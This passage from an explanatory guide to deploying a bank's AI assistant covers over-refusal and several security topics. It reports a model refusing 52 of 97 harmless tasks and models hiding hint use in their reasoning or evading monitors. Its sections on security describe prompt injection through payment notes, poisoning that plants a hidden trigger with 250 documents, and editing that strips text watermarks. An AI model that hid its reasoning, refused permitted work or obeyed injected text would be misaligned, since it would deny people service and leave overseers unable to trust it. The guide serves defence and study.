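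Data filtering is therefore the most durable control for released weights, though not a permanent one. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training material than running more steps. The dataset and tests they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be even harder to assemble.

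The bank can still use an open-weight model safely on its own servers, because its customers would reach the model only through the bank's software, with every filter and limit in place. The bank's choice doesn't affect what fraudsters do with their own copies.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

Until recently, companies largely decided for themselves what their image generators would refuse. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), introduced the ban. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it, and the Council and Parliament both added versions of it later, according to *Digital Omnibus on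 AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

The ban covers more than apps sold for this purpose. According to the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider also breaks the law if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material.

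A company with a general image generator therefore has to do much of the work described in this section and keep evidence of it. Because software can't tell whether the person in a photograph has consented, the simplest safeguard is to refuse all realistic intimate images of real people. The law is less clear about released weights. It covers outcomes that don't require "significant technical modification", so providers may argue about how much retraining counts as significant. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

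Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies. A nudification app with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. Cutting off users' access to such apps may therefore matter more than fining the owners. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, app stores are often the main way people reach these apps. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

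## Defending against attacks through content, data and tools

A fraudster who wants the bank's assistant to forge a letter has to log in and ask for it, but someone attacking the bank's customers can put hostile text where the assistant will read it and wait for an honest customer to ask a question. A classifier that looks for harmful requests may miss this attack because the customer's question is harmless. An attacker may also tamper with training data, or with software the bank installs, before any customer uses the system.

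### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases had a similar weakness when websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, because the database ran any commands hidden in that text. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equivalent, so the bank's instructions and a stranger's payment note reach the model as one piece of text, and it can mistake one for the other.

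Steve Wilson co-chairs the security project that publishes the best-known ranking of these risks. He told the security firm ReversingLabs that prompt injection seemed largely avoidable with enough care when the ranking began three years ago. He says that assumption proved false and that attackers are now improving faster than models are learning to detect them.

The harm from prompt injection depends on which data and tools the model can access. If the assistant could only answer general questions, a hostile note could make it give a wrong answer. With access to account records, it could also reveal a customer's finances, and with a tool for sending letters, it could send those details to a stranger. The bank's rule that the assistant may not move money therefore protects customers' funds even when the model fails completely, provided the bank enforces the rule by not giving the assistant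 a payment tool.

### The OWASP ranking

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Rank | Risk | Rank in 2025 | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A payment note makes the assistant give out a fraudster's telephone number |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The assistant shows a customer someone else's balance |
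| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant has a tool for changing addresses that it never needs |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The bank installs a connector that someone has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Hostile training documents change how the model behaves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One message sets off hundreds of expensive steps |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant quotes last year's overdraft fee |
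| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A customer gets the assistant to reveal its standing instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search index returns another customer's documents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The bank's web page automatically loads a link that the model wrote |

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for its classifiers to sort. Wilson gave ReversingLabs both figures. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because OWASP didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people.

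The practitioner vote and the incident record differ most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

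The weights don't fully explain the result. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, apparently second in both sources, would have scored 2 and ranked first. OWASP must therefore have weighted something more detailed than ranks, or adjusted the order by judgement.

OWASP's explanation is plausible, but the short incident record can't confirm it, because the record would also be short if criminals seldom tried the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a public competition. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant checking a user's email. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the model took the harmful action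 and its reply gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

These rates are higher than a real attacker should expect, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The models are also about a year old. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended financial transactions. Still, every model tested was vulnerable when people tried hard enough. The results also suggest that the incident record is short partly because customers can't report an attack that leaves no sign in the reply.

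After using a ranking to decide where to start, the bank can use a taxonomy to check that its tests have not missed a kind of attack. NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, focused on agents, on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft has the same title as a March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a hostile payment note arrives while the system is in use, from someone who controls one short field and may know nothing about the bank's software. A poisoned training document arrives months earlier, from someone who may never have heard of the bank. The bank has to test for hostile notes, but it can do little about poisoned training documents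 except question its supplier and limit the model's tools.

### Poisoned data, compromised components and unsafe output

Poisoning means putting hostile examples into a model's training data. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much text and the poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016% of that text.

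The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and nobody knows whether it would take more documents to cause more harmful behaviour or to poison a much larger model. But the result means a developer can't rely on a large dataset for protection. It also gives the bank another reason not to train a model on customers' conversations, since 250 conversations are only 0.025% of a month's total. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger because the model behaves normally without it.

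According to SC Media, OWASP includes third-party models, training data, model files and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour) in the supply chain, alongside ordinary software. The bank should keep a list of these components with their versions and sources, and install only files with a valid digital signature from the publisher. A signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it, but not that the file was safe when it was signed, so the bank should also give each component access only to the data it needs.

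Unsafe output handling occurs when other software uses a model's output without checking it. A web page that automatically loads links or images in a reply could send a customer's data to an outsider before she clicks anything. The bank can avoid this by displaying replies as plain text and allowing links only to its own website. Its software can also check every telephone number presented as the bank's own against the official list and block any that isn't on it. The assistant then can't present a fraudster's number as the bank's, even if the model has mistaken a payment note for an instruction.

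### Making the model harder to fool

Developers can train a model to give retrieved text less authority, and deployers can mark that text as untrusted or use a filter to remove suspicious passages. These measures are fairly easy to add, and training seems to have helped a great deal. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 949 combinations of a harmless task and a hostile instruction. Without outside defences, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5.

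If the 949 cases were independent, the absence of any successful attack would put the true success rate against GPT-5.5 below about 0.3%, by the rule of three. But the cases combine only 97 tasks with 35 hostile goals, so they aren't independent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. Models that resist attacks may also refuse harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even when they contained no attack, possibly because the test environment looked like a security test.

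Testers who adapt their attacks to a defence have defeated most of the published defences that rely on detection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences of several kinds under fixed and adaptive attacks. One detection filter, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks on this agent near zero, but only one of them, Progent, did the same against adaptive attacks. Progent restricts which tools an agent may use and doesn't need to recognise hostile text.

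The customer's wording also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user let the content determine the action instead of naming one. "Do whatever my landlord's message asks" is much riskier than "Draft a letter to my landlord about the deposit", and the bank can have its assistant ask for an explicit instruction when the customer hasn't named an action.

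### Limiting what a fooled model can do

OWASP's main advice is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when that happens. The bank can do this in four steps.

The first is least privilege, which means giving each part of the system only the access its job requires. The bank removes every tool that isn't needed for a permitted use, then narrows the others. It replaces a general tool for editing accounts with one that can only waive a single listed fee, using the amount in the account record. Like retrieval, the tool works only for the logged-in customer, and its permission expires when she logs out. If she asks only about opening hours, the software doesn't offer the model the waiver tool.

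Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, argues in ReversingLabs' article that restricting agents also stops them from finding and repairing their own security gaps. He would rather detect failures quickly and let the system adapt. That could work for mistakes the bank can reverse, such as a wrong waiver, but it is poor protection against a leak of a customer's account history, which the bank can't undo.

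The second step is to separate untrusted text from the tools. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this rule to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
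|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests that aren't on the list fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads untrusted text | Hostile text can still alter the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can falsify its own answer, and some tasks don't divide this way |
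| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text and has no tools | The second model's output can still contain the attacker's words |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Hostile text can still alter the content of an action |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its final reply | The reply can't take account of details in the message |

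The action selector fits fee waivers well. The model reads the customer's message and picks "request a waiver of this fee" from a short list, without seeing any payment notes. Drafting a letter about a disputed payment needs more flexibility because the assistant has to use the transaction records.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code designs. If a customer asks the assistant to write to her gym about an $80 payment, it would work like this:

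1. A privileged model sees only her request and writes a short program: find the payment, extract its details, draft the letter and show it to her.
2. A quarantined model without tools reads the payment record and extracts the details.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the bank's rules, for example that her transaction data may go only to the merchant concerned.

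A malicious payment note could put a false detail in the letter, but it could not add a waiver or a second letter because the program includes neither. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, and performed comparably on ordinary tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar benefit but a larger drawback. They tested systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and ran CaMeL on each agent. The average success rate of attacks across the five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining attacks succeeded because one agent had passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. When the researchers sent such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded in 4,745 cases. These were fixed attacks, so the figures don't show how well CaMeL resists adaptive ones. CaMeL's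 design is stronger evidence for it, since hostile text cannot add a step to the program. This guarantee still depends on the interpreter, which can fail to track where some values came from.

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channel reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data, so it couldn't add a step if the data made one necessary. The bank's tasks are shorter and more predictable, so its loss should be smaller, but the bank would have to measure this. CaMeL didn't measurably improve security for GPT-5.5 on this test, because no attack had succeeded without it. A bank using that model would give up some task completion to protect against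 attacks that the test didn't include.

The third step is to have a person confirm consequential actions. Ordinary software should generate the request and state the actual action, such as "Send this letter to City Gym?", because a manipulated model might describe it misleadingly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the bank should ask rarely. Customers can confirm letters, but staff should confirm waivers, because a customer gains from a waiver and may have planted the hostile text herself. If staff check only waivers above $50, and 5% of the 20,000 monthly requests exceed that amount, the work takes about eight hours a month at 30 seconds per request.

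The fourth step is to cap spending, both on waivers and on computing. One message to an agent can set off long reasoning, repeated tool calls and retries. Suppose a normal conversation costs the bank 2 cents in computing, or $20,000 a month across all conversations, and an attacker finds messages that each set off 300 steps at 5 cents a step. Two thousand of these would cost $30,000 but make up only 0.2% of the month's conversations, so limiting the number of messages would hardly help. A cap of 50 cents per conversation would reduce the cost to $1,000, and would also stop an agent that got stuck in a loop without being attacked. Invicti reports that OWASP now recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for this reason. The bank should transfer honest customers who reach the cap to staff.

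### What a waiver limit saves

The bank can estimate its loss from forbidden waivers with a simple formula:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × waiver limit

This assumes that every successful attacker gets the maximum. Multiplying attempts by a success rate is reasonable, since successes in the competition rose roughly in line with attempts. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month, 5% succeed and the limit is $100. The expected loss is $5,000 a month. The bank can reduce it to $500 either by cutting the success rate to 0.5% or by lowering the limit to $10.

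| Change | Loss today | Attackers learn to get around the new defence | Half of all attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Success rate cut from 5% to 0.5% | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Waiver limit cut from $100 to $10 | $500 | $500 | $5,000 |

If attacks became ten times as successful, losses would increase tenfold with either the lower limit or the improved model. But attackers can undo the model's improvement, while no wording can make the software waive more than $10. Sudden jumps in the success rate are a realistic danger, as some strategies in the competition worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

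The bank's risk register is a poor test of these options because it allows 20 forbidden waivers a month, whatever their size. The harder model would pass with five waivers and the $10 limit would fail with 50, although the loss today is the same. The bank should instead cap the total value of forbidden waivers at $2,000 a month.

Because the average fee is $30, a $10 limit would send nearly every request to staff, which would take the 167 hours a month calculated earlier. At $40 an hour, that is about $6,700, more than the $4,500 the bank saves today. The bank would do better to have its software check the fee policy before granting any waiver, as it should already do for fairness. A manipulated model could then request a forbidden waiver but not grant one, and customers who qualify could still get up to $100. Hostile text might still make the assistant waive a small fee that the customer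 hadn't asked about, using up her one waiver for the year. The software should therefore also check that she chose the fee herself.

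## Documenting the system and marking its output

If ordinary software decides fee waivers, the bank can tell a refused customer which rule she failed, and she can decide whether to appeal. A hundred-page report on the model wouldn't help her, though an auditor might need one. Transparency takes four forms because its readers have different decisions to make:

| Form | Reader | Decision it should support |
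|---|---|---|
| Documents about the model and system | Deployers and auditors | Whether to use the system for a task, and what to test first |
| Notice that an AI is answering | Customers | Whether to check the answer or ask for a person |
| Marks on generated content | Anyone who receives a letter, picture or recording | Whether to look for other evidence of where it came from |
| Explanation of one answer | The person it affects, and complaints staff | Whether to accept, correct or contest it |

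### Model cards, data sheets and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed a short standard document for trained models. A model card states the model's purpose, the uses its developer advises against, how the developer tested it, and how the results differ between groups of people. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for data. A datasheet records why the data was collected, what it contains, how it was cleaned and who maintains it. A system card covers a model together with its filters, tools and instructions. Leading developers publish system cards with most major models, and some of these cards are more than a hundred pages long.

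A developer's card can't describe the bank's assistant, which has its own instructions, records and waiver tool. The bank has to write that card itself, largely from its risk register and test results. For the parts it cannot see, it needs answers from the developer:

- Which version of the model will the bank get, how long will it stay available, and how much notice will the bank have of a change?
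- Which uses does the developer forbid, and which weaknesses does it know about?
- How many cases did each test have, in which languages and at which settings, and can the bank repeat it?
- What kinds of text did the model train on, and how much did they overlap with the test questions?
- How long does the developer keep the bank's inputs, and does it train on them?
- Which filters run on the developer's side, and how many harmless requests do they refuse?
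- Does the model mark its output, and do any settings switch the mark off?
- Whom does the bank contact about a security flaw, and how will the developer report its own incidents?

The answers have to be specific enough to act on. If a table showed that 2% of the training text is Spanish, the bank would know to test the system carefully in Spanish. "Trained on publicly available data" doesn't help it decide anything.

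### What developers disclose

Little public information is available on several of these points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, including a versioning protocol, a change log and a data retention policy. The average score was 40.69, reported as 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

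Training data, computing power and the effects of models after release were among the weakest areas. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so customers can't rule out that a model was trained on the test questions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 probably overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also changed its indicators for the first time and made several stricter, so the same disclosure could earn fewer points.

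The rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 had a similar problem. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published, while in 2024 they asked companies to write reports for the index, which accounted for much of the improvement. In 2025 only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Still, some of the decline in scores is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing the energy it used for training.

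The index doesn't appear to have a 2026 edition. The journal version of the paper by Wan and colleagues is dated 2026 but covers the 2025 edition, so the scores are a year old.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and perhaps business customers ask more questions. A high score reflects how much a company publishes, so the bank still has to test whether its model quotes fees correctly.

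### Telling customers that they face an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. The bank is probably the assistant's provider, so this duty would fall on the bank rather than on the company that trained the model.

The European Commission (2026) published guidelines on the article in July. People must get the notice by their first interaction. The Commission considers a line in the terms and conditions insufficient by itself, and the same goes for a general statement that a website uses AI. It also considers the word "assistant" ambiguous, so the bank can't just put "Your assistant" above the chat window. "You are chatting with an AI system" would do.

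One prominent notice is likely to be enough in most cases. The Commission expects reminders to be needed where people are more easily misled, such as in financial advice and complaints handling. The assistant should therefore repeat the notice when a customer disputes a refused waiver. It must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

If an employee has AI draft a reply, properly reviews it and sends it herself, the customer doesn't need a notice. The duty still applies if staff are merely able to step in. The article doesn't require notice to a landlord that the assistant drafted his tenant's letter, because he receives it from the tenant and never interacts with the system.

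If the bank repeated the notice in every message, customers would learn to ignore it. The bank should put a button for reaching a person beside the notice, so that customers who would rather not rely on the assistant can switch right away.

### Signed records and statistical watermarks

A landlord might still want to know where the letter came from. Developers mark content in two main ways, which fail under different conditions.

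One way to mark output is to attach a signed record to the file. The leading standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When software creates a picture, it writes a record of what made the file and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the record with a secret key. A reader's software checks the signature against a public certificate and recomputes the hash. If both match, nobody has changed the picture or the record since the signing. The check can't establish that the picture shows a real event.

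These records are easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot, changing the format or even resaving the file can remove them. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven.

Plain text has nowhere to attach such a record, so developers put a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a simple version, software uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary in half, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick its next word from one of the halves. The split changes at every word, so a reader sees nothing unusual. Someone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured half.

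Suppose a letter from the bank's assistant has 200 words, and 130 of them come from the favoured half. Unmarked text would have about 100. The test divides the difference by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (130 − 100) ÷ √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

Unmarked text would have at least 130 favoured words only about once in 75,000 letters, so the letter almost certainly carries the mark.

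Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A model normally uses a random number to choose between equally good words, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a key and a few preceding words supply the randomness instead. No word becomes more likely overall, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it. When Google DeepMind used the method on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings showed no statistically significant difference between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

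### Why a missing mark proves nothing

In the simple scheme, if *s* is the share of favoured words and *n* the number of words, the score is

*z* = 2(*s* − 0.5)√*n*

A 50-word reply with the same 65% share scores only 2.1, which about 2% of unmarked texts would also reach. Factual text is even harder to identify because it leaves the model fewer choices. A model that has to write "$25 on 12 March" can't substitute another amount or date. If the share falls to 55%, a 200-word letter scores 1.4, and a text needs 1,600 words to reach 4. Most of the assistant's replies are short and full of figures, so they would be nearly impossible to identify.

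Editing weakens the mark quickly. Suppose someone replaces half of the 200 words at random. The pattern survives only where a word and the one before it both remain, which is about 50 places. About 32.5 of the words in those places are favoured, as are 75 of the other 150 by chance. That total of 107.5 gives a score of 1.1, which unmarked text reaches about one time in seven. A determined person can automate the editing. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, describes a tool whose developer says it removes Claude's watermark.

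Many AI-generated texts were never watermarked. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking step, and one developer's key can't be used to detect another's text. Anthropic warns that six of its older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably if a customer changes the temperature. A bank that lowers the temperature on one of these models to get more consistent answers could lose the watermark without noticing.

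Suppose 30% of the letters a landlord receives are AI-generated, and a detector finds a mark in 40% of those and in none of the others. The chance that an unmarked letter is AI-generated is then 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.70), or about 20%, which is only about 10 percentage points lower than before the check.

Detecting a mark doesn't settle authorship either. If a customer writes a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it, the translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that proofreading alone may also trigger detection, although Anthropic expects light corrections to involve too few word choices for that. False matches become a problem when someone tests many texts. A university that checks 100,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about three at a threshold of *z* = 4 and about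 2,300 at *z* = 2. It shouldn't discipline a student on the score alone.

A mark on AI output does not show whether the content is true. A fake bank letter that a fraudster types by hand has no watermark, while the bank's own letter may have one if the bank used AI to write it.

### The laws and their dates

| Rule | In force | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | Providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of what they trained on |
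| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels where content could mislead, and hidden labels in file metadata |
| California's training-data law (AB 2013) | 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI post a summary of their datasets |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | Developers of the largest models publish safety frameworks and a report with each new model |
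| AI Act, Article 50: notice and visible labels | 2 August 2026 | Providers tell people they face an AI; deployers label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
| AI Act, Article 50: machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Providers mark generated text, images, audio and video |
| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | 2 August 2026 | Large providers put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and offer a free detector |

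The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the later date for marking. Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, is a voluntary way to comply. The Commission says it has about 190 signatories. They must put both a signed record and a watermark on images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text below 200 tokens needs no mark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers it the only technology that meets the criteria for the signed record.

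As the assistant's provider, the bank probably has to mark its letters. It can rely on the developer's watermark for the text, but if the bank's own software turns the text into a PDF, that software has to add the signed record. Chat replies will mostly be shorter than 200 tokens. The landlord may not be able to check a letter's wording himself, because the code lets signatories restrict text detectors to expert users such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Anyone who can check may also have to try each developer's tool until signatories make their detectors work together, which they must do by 2 February 2027.

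The laws differ most on who must act once content spreads. China requires platforms to check for hidden labels and tell users what they find. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks. California will require large platforms to detect and display provenance data from January 2027. A hidden mark does little for ordinary readers unless their platform or app displays it.

### Whether a model's reasoning explains its answer

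Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out what determined the answer, which makes it an unreliable explanation for the bank to show a customer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

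Models can also give plausible reasons for contradictory answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports that some models, asked separately whether X was larger than Y and whether Y was larger than X, answered yes to both and argued for each answer. GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself this way on 13% of the question pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04%. Better models may therefore be more consistent, but consistency doesn't establish that their stated reasoning includes everything that influenced their answers.

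Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google found this in 2026, when it accidentally penalised shortcuts that appeared in a model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them more than tripled.

One reasonable objection to the hint experiments is that a model can follow a hint without reasoning, so it has little need to mention the hint. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to complete without written steps. Written reasoning is therefore useful for supervising an agent on a long task.

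A fee waiver is simple enough that the model could decide without written reasoning, so the customer's dialect could affect the decision without appearing in that reasoning. In *Race and Gender Bias As An Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (2025), Karvonen reports that the models' reasoning in the hiring experiments described earlier gave no sign of the bias in their decisions. The bank can check its own assistant by reusing its matched pairs of requests. If 30 decisions change with the dialect and the reasoning mentions dialect in none of them, staff can't rely on the reasoning to find unfair refusals.

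The bank should explain a decision from its records. To reconstruct a waiver decision, staff need the customer's message, the policy passage, the account facts, the versions of the model and instructions, and the result. If each of these five items is independently missing from the log in 0.05% of cases, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9995⁵, or about 0.25%. That is about 50 of the 20,000 monthly decisions, above the bank's limit of 20. The bank can meet the limit by having the software save all five items before it tells the customer the result. Where software applied the policy, the explanation can then be short and exact: "We waived a fee for you on 3 February, and the limit is one a year."

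### Whether disclosure changes anything

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that people rarely read or use mandatory disclosures in areas such as credit and medicine. A customer who learns that she is talking to an AI will probably carry on if the wait for a person is 40 minutes. Developers also seem to face little pressure to be transparent. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies try to avoid very low rankings but have no strong reason to be highly transparent.

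Labels can also disadvantage publishers who disclose their use of AI. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that people engage much less with media once they learn that AI made it. This suggests that labels affect readers, but it also gives publishers a reason to remove them.

Nobody can check the other controls without disclosure. The bank can't know when to repeat its tests unless the developer announces changes to the model. If the logs omit the policy passage, an auditor can't tell a wrongful refusal from a correct one, and so can't check the fairness limit. These disclosures matter even if no customer reads them, because a few readers have the skill to understand them and the power to act. The bank can refuse to renew a supplier's contract, and its chief compliance officer can have waivers stopped until the logs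 are complete.

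## When a control for one risk worsens another

Complete logs help the bank explain a refused waiver, but they also expose more data if someone steals them. Many controls have side effects like this. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) considers every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty, and describes how work on one can harm the other. For example, differential privacy can amplify biases in the training data. The bank needs to know which of these side effects are likely in its own assistant, and how large they are.

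### Comparing 121 models

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 language models, with more than 5,000 test runs in all. They combined the results into nine scores from 0 to 100, which they call services:

- hallucination
- code security
- safety alignment, meaning how well a model avoids harmful content
- over-refusal
- adversarial robustness, meaning accuracy on questions reworded to cause mistakes
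- jailbreak resistance
- robustness to unusual writing styles
- privacy
- fairness

A high score is always good, so a high over-refusal score means that a model declines few harmless requests.

Models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between the two scores was −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). Squaring it gives 0.15, so differences in jailbreak resistance account for only about 15% of the variation in over-refusal. A bank can therefore find models that resist jailbreaks well and refuse few harmless requests.

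Privacy was nearly unrelated to the other scores. Its correlations with them had an average size of 0.13, and six of the eight were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Deniz and colleagues conclude that standard safety training doesn't address privacy. This seems too strong, because privacy's correlation with safety alignment was 0.38, almost as large as the one between jailbreak resistance and over-refusal.

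Correlations across models can't show what would happen if a developer made a particular model stricter, because a cautious company may separately train its models to resist jailbreaks and to avoid sensitive topics. The 121 models also aren't independent cases. Five sizes of Qwen3.5, for example, all score above 98 on jailbreak resistance and about 79 on over-refusal. Some developers have improved both scores at once. Between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5, jailbreak resistance rose from 70.5 to 98.5 and the over-refusal score from 67.2 to 82.3.

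The weak correlations for privacy also do not show that privacy controls have no side effects. Few of these models are likely to have used a strong control such as differential privacy, so the comparison is little evidence of what such a control would do.

### Privacy losses and a collapse in robustness

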